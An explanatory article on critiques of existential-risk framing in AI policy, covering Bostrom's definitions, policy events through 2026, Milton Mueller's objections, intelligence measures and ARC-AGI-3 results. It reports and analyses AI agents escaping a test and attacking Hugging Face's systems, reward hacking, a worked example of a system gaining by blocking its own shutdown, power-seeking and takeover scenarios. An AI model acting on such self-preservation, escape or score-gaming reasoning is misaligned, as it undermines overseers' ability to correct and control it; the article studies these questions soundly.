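# Critiques of existential-risk framing in digital and internet policy

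## What is the existential-risk framing, and who objects to it?

In debates over artificial intelligence (AI) and other digital technology, existential-risk framing means treating the prevention of human extinction, or of an equally permanent disaster, as the main purpose of policy. The idea comes from academic philosophy, and few governments paid it much attention until 2023, when two open letters and an international summit put it on official agendas. Interest fell in 2025, when governments turned to economic and strategic competition, and recovered strongly in the second half of 2026.

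Critics of the existential-risk framing object for different reasons. Some study the institutions behind the internet and regard the feared machine as a conceptual mistake. Some distrust the large technology companies, whose executives are among the most prominent people warning of catastrophe. Others work on catastrophic risk and object to how their own field has approached it. Commentators often group these arguments together, but a good reply to one may not answer another.

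### What counts as an existential risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, wrote that the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

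The second half of that definition makes the category much wider than extinction. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, and only "bangs" involve sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but humanity never develops further. In a "shriek", some advanced successor to present humanity arises, but in a very narrow and mostly undesirable form. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses whatever made it worth having. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference entry on a website for AI safety researchers, lists permanent global totalitarianism beside extinction as an example. By contrast, Bostrom counted a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, as endurable because humanity could recover, though he added that "endurable" did not mean acceptable.

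The definition is broad enough that a permanent worldwide tyranny, set up to prevent extinction by AI, would itself be an existential catastrophe. People on both sides tend to miss this. A consistent defender of the framing therefore has to count concentrated power as the same kind of harm as extinction.

The definition also covers risks that later prove unfounded. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible. Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk at the time, arguing that people can only act on their best current estimate. So showing that a danger is unproven does not rule out an existential risk in this sense. A critic needs to argue that the probability is negligible on present knowledge, or that the proposed policies would not reduce it.

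In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, Bostrom gave a reason to put such risks ahead of other aims. He wrote that on many theories of value, even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value, which is the reduction in probability multiplied by the value of what humanity would lose. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the future could hold a trillion lives. A measure that cuts the chance of losing them by one in a million is then worth a million lives in expectation (10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶), more than most ordinary policies can offer. The weakness of this reasoning is that if the potential loss is large enough, even a guess at the probability yields an impressive product, and there is no record of past extinctions by AI from which to estimate that probability.

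In the original list, Bostrom ranked the possible "bangs" roughly by likelihood and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after nanotechnology misuse, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation that humans might unknowingly be living in. His example was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator to do so, killing the person who asked.

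Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less capable hypothetical system that could match or exceed humans at most intellectual tasks. Researchers dispute the definition of AGI, and some use the two terms almost interchangeably. Misalignment is a gap between what a system's designers intend and what the system pursues. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

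American officials have recently blurred the meaning of these terms. In September 2026 the White House said that President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. American officials who say "SI" usually mean any kind of AI, including chatbots.

### How the framing entered policy

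Framing a policy issue means choosing a problem, a cause and a remedy, and the choice of problem largely determines the other two. For example, a company may train a language model on text copied from the web. To a copyright lawyer, the problem is unpaid use, the cause is the copying, and the remedy lies in copyright law. To someone who fears extinction, the problem is that people may lose control of a later, stronger model. The cause is that capability is advancing ahead of safety research, and the natural remedy is to limit how fast or how far anyone may develop such models. Both can be right about the same model. But a limit on development affects every user and industry at once, so the choice of frame matters a great deal to digital policymakers.

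The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, was the first of the two public appeals. Its signatories, eventually 31,810 of them, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The laboratories did not pause. The fears in the letter ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace humans and loss of control of civilisation. Its first footnote cited both a well-known paper on the harms of existing language models and Bostrom's book on superintelligence. The signatories also wanted new regulators, audits, liability for harm and the tracking of large pools of computing power.

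Ten weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a much shorter text that dealt only with extinction. Its single sentence ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No one from Meta's leadership signed. The sentence identified a problem without giving a cause or a remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, hinted at a remedy in his comments, calling for the level of international effort that countries had made against nuclear war. Critics have returned ever since to the statement's two most striking features, the nuclear comparison and the company heads among the signatories.

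Governments adopted a weaker version of the framing. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), representatives of 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The text does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and it mentions fairness, bias and privacy before it discusses frontier risks. The next summit's declaration, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists leaders of only ten countries and the European Union, without China, in the copy published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

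Government priorities changed in early 2025. In January President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and, a day later, announced the Stargate data-centre project with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. In February the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of a further summit, in Paris, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fear of AI faded, but the belief in very powerful AI seems to have survived. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) asked why policymakers nevertheless behaved as if it were. A government that expects AGI soon can as easily conclude that it must build it first as that it must stop its development.

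Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, recalled in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had been hard in this period to convince most policymakers and companies that anything but a laissez-faire attitude made sense, because AI looked like one more consumer product. He wrote that companies like his had therefore concentrated on modest requests, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. Campaigners asked for more. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The call has collected 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

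The existential-risk framing returned in 2026 after AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test in July and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company. An opinion piece on Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, recounts what followed in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned, warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives", and his post drew 153 million views in 36 hours. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Amodei called for slower development, and members of Congress proposed measures ranging from reporting duties to a ban on superintelligence. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, spoke of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

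By then the subject was ordinary political news. Scribner (2026) covered it for the news site Axios in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argued in TIME against waiting for another warning shot. In *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, Brookings, a Washington policy institute, put the question to its own scholars. These pieces show that the view the critics oppose now has a much larger audience than it did a year earlier. They aren't evidence that the danger is real, and some of them simply follow other news coverage.

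The warnings have also become more specific. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Paul Christiano headed safety at the American government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He hopes people will be less reckless than that, but he still considers the risk under realistic policies exceptionally high. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in the same month as Christiano that humanity might lose control of self-improving systems, Common Dreams reported.

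Official positions at the end of 2026 are split. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), nine governments and nine companies agreed on 9 November to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework covers misuse and "model misalignment, including loss of control". Developers also promised to have a way to shut down models within their control, even during training. The signatories include Britain, France, Japan, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

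That same month, Washington instead signed a declaration with nine partners on securing AI supply chains against theft, smuggling and economic coercion, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, also that month, Trump admitted that AI had some bad elements but rejected any global regulation of it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) offers the explanation that once officials define technological primacy as a matter of national security, they can present any slowdown as the strategic danger.

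The United States and China did agree on something narrower. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the American Treasury secretary announced that no major military operation should start without a person involved, and he insisted that competition would continue. In the Chinese account, which went a little further, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to a report by the state agency Xinhua in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An emergency channel for AI incidents, which officials had discussed in September, was still not working in mid-November, VOA reported. In early December, several large developers, including Google and Nvidia, accepted ten voluntary principles for "human-centred" AI that grew out of a meeting with King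 Charles III, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

Diplomats now routinely refer to loss of control over AI. But preventing extinction is not the main purpose of either the Bletchley or the Paris text, and both mention the danger alongside misuse, innovation and wider adoption. Campaigners and some researchers, executives and legislators use the existential-risk framing in the strict sense. Critics who describe it as the ruling doctrine of governments overstate their case, though it has plainly shaped what governments meet to discuss.

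### The objections and the people who make them

Critics make three different complaints about the framing. The first is that the feared outcome is impossible, or that nobody has given good grounds to expect it. The second is that pauses, licences or worldwide controls would fail or do serious damage even if the danger were real. The third is that the framing puts the wrong people in charge, whether companies, security agencies or a small circle of experts.

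These complaints are logically independent, as the reactions to Wang's warning collected by Common Dreams illustrate. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, denied that superintelligence was coming and said the danger was the "technofascists" who control the software. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, took the danger of superintelligence seriously enough to want an immediate halt to the training of new frontier models. Like Prescod-Weinstein, though, he did not want the industry in charge. He objected to a debate that takes "its cues from the AI industry" and noted that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down.

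The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts the premise of existential risk from AI but does not oppose rules. Its title refers to the habit of quoting a personal probability of catastrophe. The two authors, who made their careers disputing apocalyptic claims in environmental politics, see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. They still accept that such software can do terrible damage, and they expect the useful measures to be more familiar and less sweeping than either camp supposes.

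The most developed critique comes from internet governance, the field concerned with how people make and apply the shared rules, technical standards and procedures that keep the internet working. Its central dispute is over who should make them. In multilateral governance, governments negotiate with one another, as they do over a treaty or in the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. In multistakeholder governance, companies, technical experts, civil society and governments all take part, as they do in ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Many scholars of the field would hesitate to call the Paris Declaration multistakeholder, even though companies signed it alongside heads of government, because no civil society body or technical association did.

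Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech's Jimmy and Rosalynn Carter School of Public Policy, is the leading figure in this group. He has studied information technology policy for four decades and directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the university. Mueller argued against the extinction scenario in a 2024 paper and then in a journal article, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In the article's subtitle, he calls AGI an illusion "that distorts and distracts digital governance".

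He mainly objects to the premise. According to the Internet Governance Project's summary, believers in the scenario make three connected errors: they assume that a machine can have general intelligence, attribute human-like drives such as self-preservation to it, and suppose that superior calculation would give it unlimited power over physical resources and institutions. He told Georgia Tech's news service that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". That remark alone doesn't refute the scenario, since people who judge politics poorly may still be right about the technology itself.

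Mueller also fears that alarm over AGI will lead to overregulation and central control of the digital economy. He prefers rules for particular uses, such as copyright law for copying data and drug regulators' rules for AI in medicine. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) rejects "AI" as a name for what governments want to govern. He argues that what people call AI is a worldwide digital ecosystem of computing devices, networks, data and software.

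Critics of corporate power start from the third complaint. They hold that talk of godlike machines, whether hopeful or fearful, flatters the firms that build them and presents private companies as the natural guardians of everyone's future. They share Mueller's suspicion of AGI but often want far stricter regulation than he does, which makes the two groups uneasy allies on legislation.

In a 2025 essay, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for treating AI as a "normal technology". They compare it to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread through the economy, and want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse rather than plan around a sudden superintelligence.

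Among the critics, reformers within existential-risk studies accept the most of the framing. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in the field, argued in 2021 that its scholars relied too heavily on one contested, technology-centred vision of a good future, and that a small, unrepresentative group should not decide for everyone which risks to take. They accept that humanity could destroy itself and want the field to keep studying that possibility, but more democratically.

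## Does the extinction scenario rest on a mistaken idea of intelligence and power?

Unlike those reformers, Mueller rejects the premise of the AI extinction scenario. He argues against it at length in his *Journal of Cyber Policy* article, *Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), his own research group, the Internet Governance Project, described an earlier version of the article as the first systematic evaluation of the assumptions behind the fear of AGI.

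To see where his objections strike, it helps to have the opposing argument in steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay it out roughly as follows. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so they give a machine an objective that is slightly wrong.
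2. Almost any objective gives the machine a reason to keep itself running and to gather resources.
3. The machine enters recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next.
4. People notice the error and try to correct it, and the machine resists.
5. By then the machine plans, persuades and predicts so much better than people do that they cannot regain control.

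Mueller's criticism of generality applies mostly to step 3, and his criticism of omnipotence to step 5. He separately disputes steps 2 and 4 by denying that machines would have drives such as self-preservation.

### Is general intelligence a coherent idea?

Mueller makes three points against the idea of general AI: researchers have no agreed definition of AGI, nobody has identified a threshold at which a narrow system becomes a general one, and a system can train itself only where success is clearly defined. A chess program can learn from millions of games against itself because the rules determine who won, but a machine can't become good at foreign policy this way because no rule determines whether a policy was wise.

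Salvaggio agrees with him about the definition, calling AGI a thought exercise rather than a practical research agenda. Salvaggio cites a survey by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, in which 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. But someone who thought AGI both possible and dangerous would have given the same answer.

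The most ambitious attempt to define intelligence, Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), predates the current debate. They compared definitions by psychologists and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this mathematically, with an agent that takes actions and an environment that returns observations and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. An intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

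The agent's score combines its results across all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
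- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.
- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure. It collects high rewards in one rather complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher, because it can exploit basic patterns in almost any environment. Deep Blue's low score fits the ordinary sense of "narrow". As Legg and Hutter remark, Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep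 Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on K, which cannot be computed. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces something, one would have to know what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, so a practical test can only estimate it. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test. Randomness, for example, has a precise mathematical definition, though no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence meets it.

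The choice of reference computer causes a more serious problem. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) imagined an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward for ever and any other brings nothing. Some reference computers give that environment almost all the weight. An agent that is optimal by the ordinary standard can then score close to zero, while an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The proof, co-written by Hutter, who had helped to invent the measure, shows that its scores are subjective. The reference computers in the proof are contrived, but Leike and Hutter knew of no accepted way to pick a natural one.

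Other critics object to the weights themselves. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects that justification.

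The weights matter because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which sceptics of general intelligence sometimes cite. It implies that no method does better on average than any other if all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter avoid this result by giving simpler environments more weight. A critic can call that arbitrary, but the world does have regularities, and people exploit them across a great many tasks, so the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that does the same.

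Mueller is right that this work sets no threshold for AGI. The scale runs smoothly from random behaviour up to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that a human would score much above some learning algorithms. But the measure does show that generality can be a coherent idea without being limitless, since it comes in degrees and has a ceiling.

### What the 2026 benchmarks add

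The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the researcher François Chollet, runs a cruder but practical test. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark of the same name consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Testers tell the model that it is playing a game and should win, but they don't explain the rules or what counts as winning. The model has to explore, infer the goal and then reach it.

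The score rewards efficiency. If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, it means only that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. The designers excluded games that did not meet this threshold.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes a model each turn of the game and controls what it can remember. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had beaten the human baseline for efficiency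 on 96% of levels.

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% caused some confusion. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, so better memory accounted for much of the gain. Scores from different harnesses therefore shouldn't be compared, but the difference is a weak reason to dismiss the result. A person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and companies sell models with such software around them.

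By late November several companies had reached similar scores, as ARC Prize's *Results* records. Others had not, even with strong results on the two earlier sets of puzzles:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
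| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

The bottom two rows support Mueller. Inkling 2 Small solves nearly all the original puzzles and almost none of the games, so a high score on one test of "general" reasoning does not guarantee a high score on the next. Practice may explain part of this. While solving a puzzle from an earlier set, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own numerical code for colours, which nobody had given it. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on ARC data, and believes that frontier models have practised, by accident or design, on puzzles much like the real ones. *PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related ones.

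The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games differ from the public ones. Even so, a rise from 0.5% to 100% in eight months could reflect better general learning, extensive training on similar games, or both.

The paper also supports Mueller's point about criteria of success. According to the paper, current reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Programming and mathematics fit that description, but much of politics and management does not. The games fit it too, since each level has a definite end, though the player has to discover what it is.

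These results make it hard to call the best systems narrow in the way Deep Blue was. They are much weaker evidence that a system can teach itself tasks for which nobody can define success, which is the ability Mueller doubts.

Recursive self-improvement may not need that ability, though. It needs a system good at AI research, a field where numerical scores are unusually common. A machine could in principle get better at building AI and remain mediocre at diplomacy. But scores can rise faster than the abilities they are supposed to measure, as the ARC puzzles suggest, so a machine that improved itself by trying to raise its scores might not become more capable in general.

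### Does a vague threshold make a risk unreal?

More general AI could be dangerous even if Mueller is right that no line separates it from narrow AI. Drunk driving is dangerous, though no precise amount of alcohol turns a safe driver into a dangerous one. Legislators set a limit because the law needs one. When Scotland lowered its limit in 2014 from 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood to 50, driving with 70 was as dangerous as it had been before.

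The vagueness of terms like "AGI" and "superintelligence" is a stronger objection to forecasts and proposed remedies than to the claim that the risk exists. Two people who predict AGI by 2030 may be predicting different things. A legislature that wants to prohibit superintelligence has to define which systems it means, and a bad definition could cover harmless products or miss dangerous ones.

Not every AI disaster would require AGI, either. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the scenario in which a machine pursues its own goals from one in which people misuse AI or cause an accident with it. They cite researchers who repurposed a drug-discovery system, as narrow as Deep Blue, and generated thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such misuse might not be able to kill everyone, but Mueller's point about generality doesn't settle that question.

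### Physical limits

Mueller argues that no machine can be all-powerful, because any machine needs energy, money and some physical means of acting, and faces physical limits and competitors. He is right, and this is a useful corrective to stories in which a clever enough program gets whatever it wants. His argument leaves open how tight these limits are.

Physics does set a minimum energy cost for ordinary computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that comes to

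1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At the minimum of 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, that power could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a single arithmetic operation is assumed to erase 1,000 bits, 20 watts would allow 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs around 10¹⁵ on 700 watts. The limit therefore allows roughly 7,000 times as many operations on a thirty-fifth of the power, or about 245,000 times as many operations per joule.

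Engineers may never get close to Landauer's limit, and operations per second are not intelligence. But to show that physics keeps machines at a safe level, Mueller would need a limit that binds somewhere near human ability, and Landauer's does not. Machines can also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

A better argument from limits is that extra thinking can achieve only so much. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow so quickly that no amount of computing will produce a reliable daily forecast for a date several months away. Human societies may be unpredictable in a similar way, and many experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. These limits count against the perfect foresight that some versions of step 5 seem to need, but they don't rule out a machine that merely predicts better than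 its opponents.

### The paperclip maker

In a 2003 essay, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal was to make paperclips, and which turned first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Mueller objects on economic grounds that each additional paperclip is worth less than the last, so a sensible producer would stop long before using up the planet.

The objection is correct for a firm. Suppose the firm can sell n million paperclips a year at 10 − n thousand dollars per million, and each million costs two thousand dollars to make. Its profit in thousands of dollars is n(10 − n) − 2n, or 8n − n². Profit peaks at $16,000 when n is 4. A fifth million would cut it to $15,000, so the firm stops at four million.

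If a machine with the objective U = n ran the factory, each extra million would be worth as much to it as the first, however far the price fell. But if it had to pay for wire and electricity out of its sales, it couldn't go beyond eight million, where profit reaches zero. That is twice the firm's output and no threat to anyone. Mueller is right that a machine with an unlimited goal doesn't thereby have unlimited money to pursue it, which the thought experiment tends to obscure.

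To go further, the machine has to take materials without paying or find another source of money, perhaps by running some other business, borrowing or committing fraud. Mueller's objection holds as long as the owners of the wire, the power stations and the land can refuse to hand them over. But to assume that they always can is to assume that the machine cannot outbid, deceive or coerce them, which is the point in dispute.

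A declining value for paperclips doesn't solve the problem either. Take the objective U = ln(1 + n), where n is now the number of single paperclips. The marginal value of another paperclip is about 1/(1 + n), which shrinks but never reaches zero, so a machine that values nothing else keeps making them. It stops only if its objective also includes a penalty for making paperclips. If the penalty is 0.001 per paperclip on the same scale, the machine stops at 999, where the marginal value has fallen to 0.001. A firm has a reason to stop because it pays for its inputs and its owners want other things, but a machine has one only if its designers build it in or someone else imposes it. Step 1 of the extinction argument is the claim that designers may fail to build it in.

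Bostrom's story has a matching weakness. It assumes a machine with the goal of increasing one quantity without limit and the power to pursue that goal. It illustrates what would follow from those assumptions but provides no evidence for either.

### How much power is enough?

The general reply to Mueller is that an AI may need far less than total power to cause a catastrophe. Some dictators have killed millions while depending on other people for food, weapons and obedience. A machine that could persuade or pay people would not need robots of its own. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over a computer network in July 2026. They came nowhere near causing a catastrophe, and the two sides disagree about how far a break-in like that is from the defeat of humanity.

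The reply sets a lower requirement for disaster but doesn't show that any machine will meet it. Each item on Mueller's list of needs is a place where people could stop a machine. Data centres need power stations, and payments go through banks. Someone who takes the scenario seriously ought to explain how a machine would get past these obstacles, and saying that it would be smarter than us explains little. But the obstacles work only if somebody notices in time and has the authority to act, so they seem a better argument for maintaining defences than for dismissing the danger.

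Competition among companies, governments and machines would make it hard for one system to take over the world. But Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control without a takeover, and that competition would cause much of that loss.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures have served human beings partly because they needed them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, whom they have to keep reasonably content. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in most of these roles, that dependence fades. A firm that insists on human managers loses to one that doesn't, and a government that draws its revenue from automated industry has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some oil states. Each change also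 makes the others harder to resist, because people who lose economic weight also lose the political influence they need to protect their economic position.

This account does not require a machine to be omnipotent, hate anyone or escape from a laboratory. If the loss of influence were permanent and severe enough, it would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's broad definition. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction, so for them the loss would count only if people eventually died out.

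There are good objections to this argument. People would start out legally owning the machines and having the vote, and they could tax automated industry or reserve some decisions for humans. Societies have adjusted to large changes in work before, though never to one in which human labour lost most of its value. The paper describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate its probability, and it is hard to say in advance which observations would refute it, because each early step looks like ordinary automation.

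The argument also depends on how general AI becomes. If machines remain poor at work with no clear measure of success, employers and governments will still need people to do it, and those people will keep much of their bargaining power. Mueller's doubts about self-training are therefore a stronger objection to gradual disempowerment than his remarks about omnipotence. Evidence would have to come from jobs such as management, negotiation and care, where a benchmark with a definite winning move is of limited help.

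## Can AI systems acquire goals of their own?

Mueller attributes the belief that machines would protect themselves to anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human motives into nonhuman things. Living things avoid death because natural selection removed the ones that didn't, and a computer program has no such evolutionary history. His opponents reply that a machine could protect itself without any urge to live. Since July 2026, both sides have also had a real case to debate, a break-in by AI agents.

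### Gaps in contracts, laws and rewards

Mueller starts by accepting that reward hacking is real, meaning that a system can score well on the measure used to train or test it without doing the intended task. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program steered its boat in circles around a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program outscored the average human player.

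Mueller compares such failures to incomplete contracts and badly drafted laws. No contract covers every situation, so one party can sometimes follow the wording while defeating the purpose. Laws have the same weakness. From 1696, England taxed houses by their number of windows, as a rough guide to the owner's wealth. Some owners bricked up windows to lower their tax, though they were no poorer.

He argues that people live with such gaps because they can correct them. Judges interpret vague clauses, legislators amend laws, and developers can change a faulty score and retrain the program. He sees no evidence that such a gap grows into an independent goal. A bad scoring rule is enough to explain the boat program's behavior, without assuming that the program had goals of its own.

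The comparison is good, but it also helps his opponents. Homeowners exploited the window tax because they had an interest in keeping their money. A machine without interests ought to be easier to deal with, but training pushes a program towards whatever raises its score, and a strong enough push may have much the same effect as an interest. Correction also takes somebody who notices the problem and can fix it, and Parliament didn't abolish the window tax until 1851.

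### Goals without desires

In the opposing argument, a "goal" is only an outcome that a system adjusts its behavior to reach. A guided missile has the goal of hitting an aircraft in this sense, because it changes course when the aircraft turns, but nobody thinks the missile wants anything.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal makes certain intermediate goals useful. He imagined a robot built only to play chess well. More computing power would help it win, and it can't win while switched off. He thought it would therefore try to gather resources and avoid being turned off, unless special precautions were taken. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

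An AI system can score higher by avoiding shutdown even if its scoring doesn't reward survival itself. For example, if a system scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, switching it off halfway through leaves it with 0.

- If it complies, it scores 0. If it has a 60% chance of blocking the shutdown and finishing, blocking is worth 0.6 on average, so blocking is better.
- If the system also loses 1 point for disobeying, blocking is worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so complying is better.
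- If the shutdown comes after the task is finished, the system already has its point and gains nothing by blocking.

In a 2022 paper on alignment and deep learning, Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann tried to explain how training might lead AI models to seek power even if they don't calculate that it would be useful. They argued that a model trained with rewards could learn to exploit its evaluators' mistakes, and could acquire goals that carry over to situations outside its training. If those goals were broad enough, seeking power would help the model achieve them.

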